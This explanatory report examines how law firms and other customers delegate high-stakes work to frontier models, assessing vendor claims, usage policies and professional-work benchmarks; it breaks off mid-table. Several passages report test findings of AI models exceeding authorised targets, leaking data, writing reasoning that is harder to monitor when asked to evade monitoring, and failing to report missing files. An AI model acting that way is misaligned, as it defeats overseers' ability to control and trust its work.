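# Delegating high-stakes professional work to frontier AI models: how it is justified and assessed

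## What does it mean to delegate professional work to an AI model?

Delegating professional work to an AI model means giving it a task and the authority to complete it, while a person or organisation remains accountable for the result. The companies that build the most capable models now sell them for legal drafting, financial analysis, clinical documentation and similar work. Customers have to decide which tasks to delegate, how much authority to give the model for each, and who reviews the result before anyone relies on it.

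A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. By itself, the model takes in text or images and produces an answer. To do a job, it usually also needs software called a harness, which gives it memory and tools such as a browser or spreadsheet, and controls which files it may open or change. The same model can do well in one harness and poorly in another, so a test score measures the two together.

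As a working definition, an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found continuing disagreement about what a system must be able to do to count as an agent. Developers also differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic's definition requires the model itself to direct the process and the use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at one step and files the output could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so a buyer should ask which sort of product is on offer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves more room for them to misread what the user wanted.

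The deliverable is the finished piece of work, such as a brief, a spreadsheet or a report. Three parties have a stake in it: the developer, which makes the model; the customer, the organisation that uses the model; and the professional, the qualified person who answers for the work. A doctor who practises alone is both customer and professional, but in a large firm the people who choose the software may never sign the work it produces.

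### Five hundred contracts

Suppose a law firm's client is about to buy a manufacturer with 500 supplier contracts. Some of them contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the supplier rights if the manufacturer gets a new owner. For example, the supplier may be able to end the contract or require the new owner to get its consent. The client wants to know which contracts have such a clause before it commits to the purchase. Junior lawyers could read all the contracts, but the firm would like a model to do it.

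The deliverable here is a table with a row for each contract. Each row states whether the contract contains a clause, quotes the wording and explains what the supplier could do. The firm is the customer, and the professional is the partner who signs the report to the client.

### Where assistance ends

A lawyer who gives a chatbot one contract and asks whether it contains a change-of-control clause is getting assistance. She chose the contract, she reads the answer, and she decides what to do about it. If she instead hands over a pile of documents and asks for a table of all such clauses, she is delegating. The model then makes decisions that somebody at the firm used to make: which documents count as contracts, whether a later amendment replaces an earlier clause, how closely a clause must match to be included in the table, and when the job is finished.

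*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly treats splitting a job into smaller tasks as only one part of delegation. The delegator also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable when the result is bad. The paper's full definition includes a transfer of "authority, responsibility, accountability", along with clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and some means for the parties to establish trust.

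Accountability is the hardest item on that list to apply to an AI model. The three Google DeepMind researchers intend their definition to cover both people and AI agents, whether they delegate the work or receive it. Much of their paper describes hypothetical markets in which an agent puts up a financial stake and can lose it if the work fails a check. A law firm's model has no stake or licence to lose. The firm can give it authority and responsibility for finishing the task, but people remain accountable, under professional duties that vary by field and country. Tomašev and colleagues warn about separating accountability from control, and borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a human expert has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there merely to absorb the liability. A partner who signs a 500-row table that she had no realistic way of checking is in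 that position.

Junior lawyers also make mistakes in the work partners delegate to them, but a decent junior who finds that a contract refers to a missing side letter will ask for it. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this zone is wide in current AI systems, which comply unless a request triggers a safety filter or breaks a standing instruction. "List every change-of-control clause" does neither, but it may still be the wrong instruction, because some contracts put the same restriction under "assignment" and never use the words "change of control". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice such gaps and challenge the request. Their paper offers a framework for achieving this but no trial to show that it works.

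### What makes a handover risky

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that are relevant to delegation, including its cost, its duration and how much its success is a matter of taste. Four matter most to a customer weighing the risk.

Criticality is the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. In the contract review, it is high overall but varies widely between contracts. Missing a clause in the contract for office plants would hardly matter, but missing one in the contract with the only supplier of an essential part could mean that the client has bought a factory that cannot run.

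Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues class mathematical proofs and formally verified code as easy to check and open-ended research as hard. The contract review has both easy and hard parts. A lawyer can check a clause the model quotes by turning to the page. Clauses the model misses do the damage, and the only full check for those is to read the contract, which is the work the firm was hoping to avoid.

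Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action's effects. In the paper's example, drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not, so reversibility depends more on the particular action than on the subject area. Until the client commits to the purchase, the firm can correct a wrong row in the table with some embarrassment. Afterwards, the supplier has rights and the client has few remedies, except perhaps against the firm.

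Uncertainty covers ambiguity in the inputs and environment, and doubt about whether the attempt will succeed. Here it comes from poor scans, missing schedules, contradictory amendments, and differences in how five hundred suppliers draft their documents.

A high-stakes task is one in which an undetected error causes serious or irreversible loss to a client, patient, customer or third party. Uncertainty affects how often the model errs, and verifiability affects how many of those errors are caught before they cause harm, so a firm can make the same task safer by making it easier to check. Two other jobs show how much these properties can vary: writing an internal memo that summarises a meeting for the colleagues who attended it, and renewing a patient's existing prescription.

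| | Internal memo | Contract review | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low: colleagues lose some time | High, but concentrated in a few contracts | High: the patient can come to harm |
| Verifiability | High: the readers were in the room | High for clauses the model reports, low for clauses it misses | High for what the record shows, low for what the patient has not mentioned |
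| Reversibility | High: the author sends a correction | High until the client commits, low afterwards | High until the patient takes the drug, low afterwards |
| Uncertainty | Low | Considerable: wording varies and documents go missing | Low for a stable patient, higher if something has changed |

The prescription and the contract review are both high-stakes but need different handling. A doctor can quickly compare a renewal with the patient's record, so checking before every renewal is practical. Rechecking a "no clause" answer takes about as much work as reading the contract in the first place. The memo's low rating depends on how the memo is used. If a partner later advises the client based on that memo alone, the task has changed and the low rating no longer applies.

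Tomašev and colleagues draw two practical rules from these properties. The first is that an agent can hold standing permissions for routine work that is low in criticality and highly reversible, but in high-stakes domains it should get access only when it needs it, only for the duration of the task, and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. The second is that a delegator should hand over a piece of work only if someone can verify the outcome, and should otherwise keep splitting it until someone can. The law firm could follow the second rule by requiring the model to quote, for each contract, the termination and assignment provisions it relied on, instead of accepting a bare "no clause". A lawyer can read those two passages far faster than forty pages. This reduces the part of the job that nobody can check quickly, though the lawyer could still miss a troublesome sentence in a schedule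 that the model never opened.

### Four degrees of delegation

The idea of handing a task to a machine by degrees is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then divided the work a machine might do into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A single system can automate each kind to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) applied the idea to modern AI with a four-step scale from no AI help to full automation.

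For professional work with current models, four degrees are enough:

1. Draft and check. The model produces the table, and a lawyer checks every row against the contract. Hardly any authority has moved, and strictly speaking this is still assistance.
2. Act on approval. The model proposes a step, such as marking a contract as clear or writing to a supplier for consent, and takes it only after a lawyer agrees.
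3. Act under watch. The model works through the pile and takes the steps itself. A lawyer follows the log, samples the results and can stop it.
4. Act alone. The table goes to the client, and no one at the firm looks at it first.

A stronger model does not automatically belong further down this list. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one that does simple sums unattended has a lot. The paper also separates autonomy from what an agent is able to do, which depends largely on its tools. For the law firm, restricting the agent's tools is as useful as restricting its autonomy. If the harness only lets the agent read the contracts and write to one spreadsheet, the agent cannot email a supplier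 at any degree of delegation.

Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They consider the operator level, where the user directs the work and the agent helps on request, well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise. The approver level suits jobs with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. At the observer level, the user can only watch the logs and press an emergency stop. They think the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps. They allow exceptions, such as a sealed test environment, or material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. Acting alone, in the list above, goes beyond their observer level, since nobody is watching.

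There is little evidence on whether people choose sensibly among these degrees when left to themselves, and it is not very encouraging. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 answers from American crowdworkers on 100 tasks, ranging from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. The most common preference was for a human to lead with AI assisting, and no task had an average preference for full automation. Trust in the machine correlated more strongly with willingness to delegate than anything else they measured. To their surprise, risk showed no statistically significant correlation with it. Each task drew only about ten answers, respondents agreed with one another very little, and the survey is seven years old, so it is weak evidence of what people would accept today.

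However, *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding about risk. In the study, 73 students carried out sixteen small tasks in a content management system, and fifty of the students had an AI assistant available. Some tasks only required looking up a record, while others required deleting one. The type of operation had no significant relationship with how much students used the assistant, and differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in use. The students were working on a test system, so a wrong deletion had no consequences for them, and professionals with a client's money at stake may well be more careful. Still, if a firm lets each lawyer decide how much to delegate, the amount is likely to depend more on the lawyer than on the contract.

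The degree of delegation in a firm's policy can also differ from the degree it practises. Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve one request after another will stop reading them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, adds to this risk. If the lawyer assigned to check every row checks the first fifty closely and skims the rest, most of the table goes to the client with more delegated to the model than anyone chose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, from the company's own usage data, that its coding agent Claude Code is working autonomously for longer. This may be because the agent has earned users' trust or because users have become lax, and the length of a run isn't enough to tell which.

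The firm can set a different degree of delegation for each kind of work that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish. It could let the agent gather and sort the documents under supervision, since a lawyer can compare the result with the manufacturer's own list of suppliers. The agent could then draft a reading of the clauses, and a lawyer could check it for the thirty or so contracts that the factory depends on and for a sample of the rest. A lawyer would have to approve the choice of which suppliers to approach for consent. The partner could handle the letters, since they would tell the suppliers about the deal and can't be recalled once sent.

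## What does a developer claim when it markets a model for the most demanding professional work?

A law firm deciding how much of a contract review to delegate to a new model will often hear about the model first from the company that sells it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI writes that the model handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" and tells users that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

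Those two statements contain five claims that each need their own evidence: the model is fast, it is accurate, it has good judgement, no rival equals it in these respects, and customers can hand it more work than before.

In the launch post, the statement about unmatched performance is the second half of a sentence about computer and browser use, meaning the model's ability to operate ordinary software and websites. A week later OpenAI published a page for business customers, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, in which almost the same words follow a list that includes professional work, software engineering and science. This broadened the claim from operating software to professional work in general. The difference matters to the law firm because an agent can move through a document system quickly and still misread the clauses it finds there.

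### Speed

The best evidence on speed comes from OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra's greater speed therefore didn't come with worse results. The score includes partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks Astra finished.

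OpenAI also reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, finish 1.9 times as fast as before. Part of that gain comes from an update to Codex, OpenAI's harness, so a customer who runs Astra in different software may not get the full speedup. OpenAI bases its claim of "unmatched speed" on a comparison with its own previous product, and the post includes no timings for rival companies' models.

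None of these figures includes the time a professional spends checking the result. If a model produces the 500-row contract table in an hour and a lawyer needs two weeks to check it, doubling the model's speed saves only half an hour.

### Accuracy

The launch post ends with a long table of test results. The rows below are the most relevant to professional work, for the three models most useful to compare. The two Claude models are Anthropic's.

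| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | 90.4% | not given | 90.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | not given | 70.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 56.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.1 |

AutomationBench, the first test OpenAI lists under professional work, is the strongest evidence for its claim. Astra scored 41.4%, more than double its predecessor's score and ten points above Fable 5.1. It led every listed rival but still missed more than half of the available marks. For a customer deciding whether to leave such a model unattended, the 41.4% matters more than the ten-point lead.

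But Astra came fourth of the six models OpenAI listed for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an outside company compiles from several tests. It scored 4.5 points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI placed this result under its "Professional" heading, so "unmatched" can't mean that Astra was best on every measure of professional work it published.

A weaker reading of the claim is that Astra won most of the tests. Astra had the top score on six of the seven professional tests, but Fable 5.1, the rival with the highest index score, has no score on four of those six or on any of the three computer-use tests. It is therefore missing from most of the comparisons that would have tested the claim. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a lack of time to test a recent model, but the missing scores don't show that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on those tests.

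The footnotes add further conditions. OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort settings, which control roughly how much the model reasons before it answers. A firm that runs 500 contracts through a lower setting should expect weaker results. OpenAI also ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. On HealthBench Professional, the test closest to clinical work, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used one of its own models, GPT-5.4, as the grader. The result may still be right, but an independent repeat would be stronger evidence. Other rows in the table, such as "Internal Data Science Tasks" (40.9% for Astra, 30.5% for Sol), come from tests that OpenAI keeps in-house, so customers can't check whether the tasks resemble their own.

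### Judgement

OpenAI says Astra has the judgement to fill routine gaps from context, ask a focused question when the answer could change the outcome, and wait for the user on consequential decisions. The company supports this with examples of everyday tasks, which show that the model can behave this way but not how often it does.

In the table, Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for Sol, and lower is better. OpenAI describes the evaluation as a measure of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. Such a test would penalize an agent for claiming to have searched a database it can't open, but not necessarily for misquoting a contract. The term "hallucination" also covers invented sources and other false statements presented as fact, so a lawyer might mistake 4.2% for the rate at which Astra invents clauses or cases.

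Much of the remaining evidence consists of testimonials. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, says in the launch post that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does" and points out unsupported assumptions. On OpenAI's product page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, Yashodha Bhavnani of the software company Box praises the model's judgement and says it was more than 10% less likely to make confidently incorrect assertions. These testimonials are some evidence, because both people have used the model on real documents, but OpenAI chose the quotations and both companies sell AI products. Bhavnani's figure also has no baseline or sample size. If the comparison model made ten confident errors in every hundred answers, a 10% reduction would leave nine.

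### Confidence to delegate

"Greater confidence" is relative to earlier models, so the claim could be true even if the new model shouldn't be trusted with a client's money. The launch post supports the claim with a test of whether a model given an impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI built a second safety test, closer to office work, from difficult business situations in which an agent might leak confidential material, delete data or give too many people access to a dashboard. OpenAI says Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Fable 5.1. The rates in the launch post are 2.4% for Astra, 22.0% for Sol and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Because OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, the rates in ordinary use should be lower, but these figures don't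 show how much lower.

The harness made a big difference here too. When OpenAI added automated review of the agent's actions, Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. A customer still using Sol, the older model, could have removed most of its disadvantage on this test by turning on that review.

This is decent evidence that Astra is less likely to do something outrageous with a customer's files, but not that its work is correct. For example, an agent might misread an assignment clause and enter "no restriction" in the correct spreadsheet cell. It would have stayed within its authority and exposed nothing, but the client may still lose its only supplier.

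OpenAI also reports a result that counts against greater delegation. In tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, its evaluators found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. The company says it takes the decline seriously and that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. The result is relevant to a firm that plans to let the agent act while a lawyer follows its log.

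The arrangements for business customers are more cautious than the headline. Enterprise access was off by default at launch, so an administrator had to enable it. Companies can restrict Astra to approved websites and applications, require approval before consequential actions, and widen access over time. OpenAI gives no safety reason for this default, which may be normal practice for enterprise software, but it does leave the decision to delegate with the customer.

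### How the wording grew

OpenAI has marketed models for professional work for about a year. It presented GPT-5.2, launched in December 2025, as an upgrade for professional knowledge work. Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* that the company's main evidence was its claim that the model surpassed industry professionals on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, and worked more than eleven times faster.

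By September 2026, OpenAI had changed "professional work" to "the most demanding professional work" in its marketing, and was also promoting trust in the model's judgement. The launch materials no longer included GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* called this an odd omission, since GDPval is OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable work, but acknowledged that it doesn't invalidate the other results. Still, OpenAI used its boldest wording so far without reporting the test that had supported its earlier, more modest wording.

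Later in September OpenAI advertised a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as having near-Astra intelligence for professional work. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which has the heading "A new standard for professional work", OpenAI promises outputs "that match industry standards". A standard can be anything from a firm's slide template to a lawyer's duty of care, so a customer should find out which one the seller means.

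Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for financial analysis, research and office documents. Thomson Reuters, which sells research software to lawyers and accountants, uses the label "Fiduciary-Grade AI". A fiduciary has a legal duty to put a client's interests first. Software has no such duty, so a buyer would need to ask what tests or contract terms support the label.

The evidence for GPT-6.2 is better in some ways. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial-analysis benchmark correctly on all five independent attempts. That is much closer to what a customer needs than a best score, because the customer usually runs a job once and relies on the result. OpenAI also says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 on a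 legal benchmark that fails any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

Comparisons with rivals still need care. OpenAI put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that the two models ran at different effort settings, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable. Fable was still ahead on the broader Artificial Analysis index, where Inc. Russia reported about 65 points for Fable 5.2 and about 62 for the new Astra.

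OpenAI released a version for lawyers on the same day, and its *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports that the model came first in an evaluation covering 24 areas of law. Prensa SC's *GPT-6.2 Astra y Sol* (2026), an Argentine article relaying a newsletter, reports that a legal version of Astra passed every required check on 53.8% of the questions in a legal research evaluation, up from about 46% in September. Despite this quick progress, a lawyer relying on the model for similar research would get answers that fail at least one check nearly half the time.

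Prensa SC also reports a warning from the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI's description of its tests of the models' abilities and risks. In some simulated workplace tests, the models did not mention problems such as missing files or unavailable tools. OpenAI says that it has added safeguards and is still investigating. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the same behavior could cause one of the worst failures in a contract review, a table that looks finished but marks "no clause" for some contracts the model never opened.

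### What the usage policies require of customers

A developer's usage policy, which customers agree to, is a good guide to what the developer thinks should not be done without a person involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, apply to all of its services, including enterprise plans, although OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

OpenAI forbids customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, in areas such as law, medicine, finance, insurance and employment. The previous version of this policy, OpenAI's *Usage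 policies* (2025), covered "high-stakes decisions". The change matters for agents because an agent may file a document or move money without making what its user would call a decision.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the result, and remains responsible for its accuracy. The individual concerned must be told clearly that AI helped to produce the advice or decision.

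In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited these duties to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text drops that limit and applies them when the recommendation concerns an individual. An employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants now needs a qualified reviewer, even if no applicant sees the output. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its revisions as clarifications, so business customers could miss this change, but those that relied on the exemption may have new requirements to meet.

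Anthropic exempts internal drafting, research and summaries that are not the final recommendation, and business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. Where the law allows, it also waives human review for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. The table gives a plausible reading of both policies for four jobs.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
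|---|---|---|
| Internal memo summarising a meeting | No specific review duty | No specific review duty |
| Contract review for a company buying a factory | Human review before high-stakes steps, if a company's interests count as "a person's" | Probably outside the high-risk duties, since the client is not an individual |
| Tax return for an individual client | Human review before submission | Qualified review and disclosure |
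| Renewing a patient's prescription | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure |

An error in the contract review could cost the client millions, but Anthropic's high-risk rules probably don't cover that work, because they exist to protect individuals. So a customer can't assume that a developer's list of high-risk uses includes all of the customer's high-stakes tasks.

For work covered by the policies, the customer has agreed not to let the model act alone, however good its judgement. This is consistent with the marketing, because a customer can "delegate with greater confidence" and still have a person review the result. But the time spent on review reduces the savings from using the model.

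Lawyers who have studied these clauses also see them as protection for the developer. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the American law firm Baker Donelson, notes that ChatGPT kept answering legal and medical questions as before after OpenAI's 2025 revision, and interprets the revision essentially as an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes disclaimers by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift the burden onto users. In its December 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Business agreements are separate and sometimes negotiable, so a customer should read the equivalent clauses in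 its own agreement before the benchmark table. Who bears a loss also depends on professional duties and the law.

### When a performance claim needs proof

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before they make it. Vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, needs no proof because reasonable buyers don't rely on it. An advertiser also may not use a customer's testimonial to convey a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly.

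DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay settled in September 2024 without admitting liability and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC's final order, issued in early 2025, bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

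Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, whose office said that at least four major hospitals in the state had used the product, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine in the September 2024 settlement, but it agreed that if it advertises such a figure, it will explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it.

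The Pieces case is the more useful of the two for someone buying a frontier model, because an error rate depends on which errors count as severe, what total the seller divided them by, and who counted them. A hospital that knew only the advertised rate couldn't have worked out how many dangerous summaries to expect in a month. The 4.2% on OpenAI's hallucination benchmark raises the same problem, even though OpenAI explains that the test concerns the model's claims about its own capabilities.

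Claims such as "74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1" are objective, and OpenAI would need test results to support them. "Unmatched judgment" looks more like puffery. "Unmatched accuracy" falls between the two, and lawyers could argue about whether a reasonable buyer would read it as a claim about test results. Advertising law gives the customer only limited protection, because a developer can have a sound basis for every number in a launch post without any evidence of how the model would handle a particular customer's work, such as five hundred supplier contracts.

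Developers have a reasonable answer to this. A launch post describes the general ability of a model with thousands of possible uses, and OpenAI can't test them all. It doesn't know how bad the firm's scans are, which harness the firm will choose, or whether the partner will really check the table. DoNotPay and Pieces each sold a product for a particular job and made claims about that job, so they could have tested the product on it directly. On this view, the customer is responsible for establishing that a model is fit for a particular use, and the access controls and usage policies are there to help.

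This seems right, but it is in tension with OpenAI's claim that businesses can put Astra to work in their existing workflows "from day one, without extensive preparation or engineering work". That may be true of connecting the software, but if the customer has to establish that the model is fit for the work, the law firm has preparation to do before it delegates anything. It could take a past deal in which its lawyers read every contract, run the model on the same documents at the effort setting it intends to pay for, and count the clauses the model missed.

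## How is accuracy on professional work measured?

A professional deliverable seldom has a single right answer. Two good lawyers will summarise the same supplier contract differently, so testers cannot mark a model's summary against one correct version. Instead, they ask experts whether they prefer the model's work to a human's, mark the work against a checklist, or count the false statements in it. The same deliverable can score well by one method and badly by another, so a customer needs to know which method produced a score before relying on it.

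### Blind comparison with human experts

The best-known test that compares models with professionals is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. As Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain in *GDPval* (2025), they started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within these they chose 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on a computer. The test then works in four steps:

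1. A professional turns a piece of real work into a task. The task consists of a request, usually with some reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times.
2. The model receives the request and the files and produces its own deliverable in one go.
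3. A different expert in the same occupation sees the deliverables without labels and ranks them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.
4. OpenAI counts how often the model's deliverable won, tied or lost.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220 that OpenAI has released, with five tasks for each occupation. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons for each model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time.

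In 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose deliverables won or tied 47.6% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard lists wins alone and wins plus ties separately, so a seller could make a model look better by quoting the second figure.

The great strength of this method is that the judge works in the profession and examines the actual file a client would receive. An expert can object to problems a checklist omits, such as a slide deck that is accurate but too tedious for any client to sit through.

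However, experts often disagree. The researchers recorded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. Agreement between human experts averaged 71%. Two graders who tossed coins would average 50%, so 71% is clearly better than chance but well short of full agreement. An average over nearly 2,000 verdicts can still be fairly stable, so the disagreement is less of a problem for ranking models than for judging a single deliverable.

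Because experts are slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an AI model to grade in their place. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the rate at which they agreed with each other, but it did worse on work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

The human comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who noticed these habits could have guessed which deliverable came from an AI model, and it's hard to know how that would have affected their judgment.

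### Why a preference is not a finding of correctness

GDPval's results show that the preferred model need not be the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy, such as following instructions and getting calculations right, but lost to the human experts mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares. When the researchers added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, mostly the layout, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, but removing the squares would matter little to a firm that wanted correct contract tables.

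Suppose the law firm's client also wants a memo on what the factory should cost. The buyer and seller have agreed on a price of eight times annual earnings. The accounts show earnings of $12 million, but a careful analyst would subtract a one-off gain of $1.5 million from selling a warehouse. That leaves earnings of $10.5 million, so the correct price is $84 million. A human expert gets this right in a plain memo with a cramped table. The model fails to subtract the gain and arrives at $96 million, in a polished memo with clear charts and a thoughtful list of risks.

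Three experts compare the two memos. Two prefer the model's because it is easier to read and covers more risks, but neither recalculates the earnings. The third checks the accounts, spots the warehouse and prefers the human's. The model wins two of the three comparisons with a memo that would cost the client $12 million. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so the agreement rate is 33%, but that figure doesn't show that the expert in the minority was right.

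A model's work can also lose a comparison and still be good enough to use. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables considered many of them acceptable. A win rate depends on the quality of the human deliverable too, so a model's flawed work can win if the human made a worse mistake.

### The latest comparison scores

The launch table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include GDPval, so the more recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the Intelligence Index. The company runs a version called GDPval-AA on the same 220 tasks.

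Despite its name, GDPval-AA measures something different from GDPval. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, two models do the same task, and an AI judge drawn from a panel of three picks the better result without knowing which model produced it. No human grades the work, and the comparison includes no human deliverables. The company converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins.

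In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857, and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Each score had a margin of error of about 26 points, so there was no clear leader. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a nine-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, but that list alone doesn't show which OpenAI models Artificial Analysis had tested.

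Artificial Analysis fixes its rating scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so the ratings only show how models compare with each other. A customer can't convert a rating of 1866 into a chance of matching a human expert. If every model on the list made the warehouse mistake, the ratings would not change.

Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The largest test of office work in the index is now AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks set in simulated business projects that last several weeks. AI judges compare the models' analysis and presentation separately, and the work also has to pass a list of yes-or-no checks. This is an improvement, because the factory memo could win on presentation and still fail the check on earnings. But the headline score combines all three measures, so the pass rate on the checks is more useful to a customer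 who cares mostly about correct figures.

### Scoring against a checklist

In this method, experts write a rubric before they see any model's work. The rubric lists the criteria a good deliverable must meet, such as "removes the warehouse sale from earnings". The model does the task, and a grader, now usually another AI model, marks each criterion as met or not met.

The score depends heavily on how the testers combine those marks. Suppose the rubric for the factory memo has 20 criteria, and the model fails the two that depend on the earnings figure. The memo scores 90% if the testers give partial credit, but zero if it must meet every criterion to pass. The scoring rule rarely appears in the marketing.

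Four current tests show the range:

| Test | Tasks | What earns the score | Leading score |
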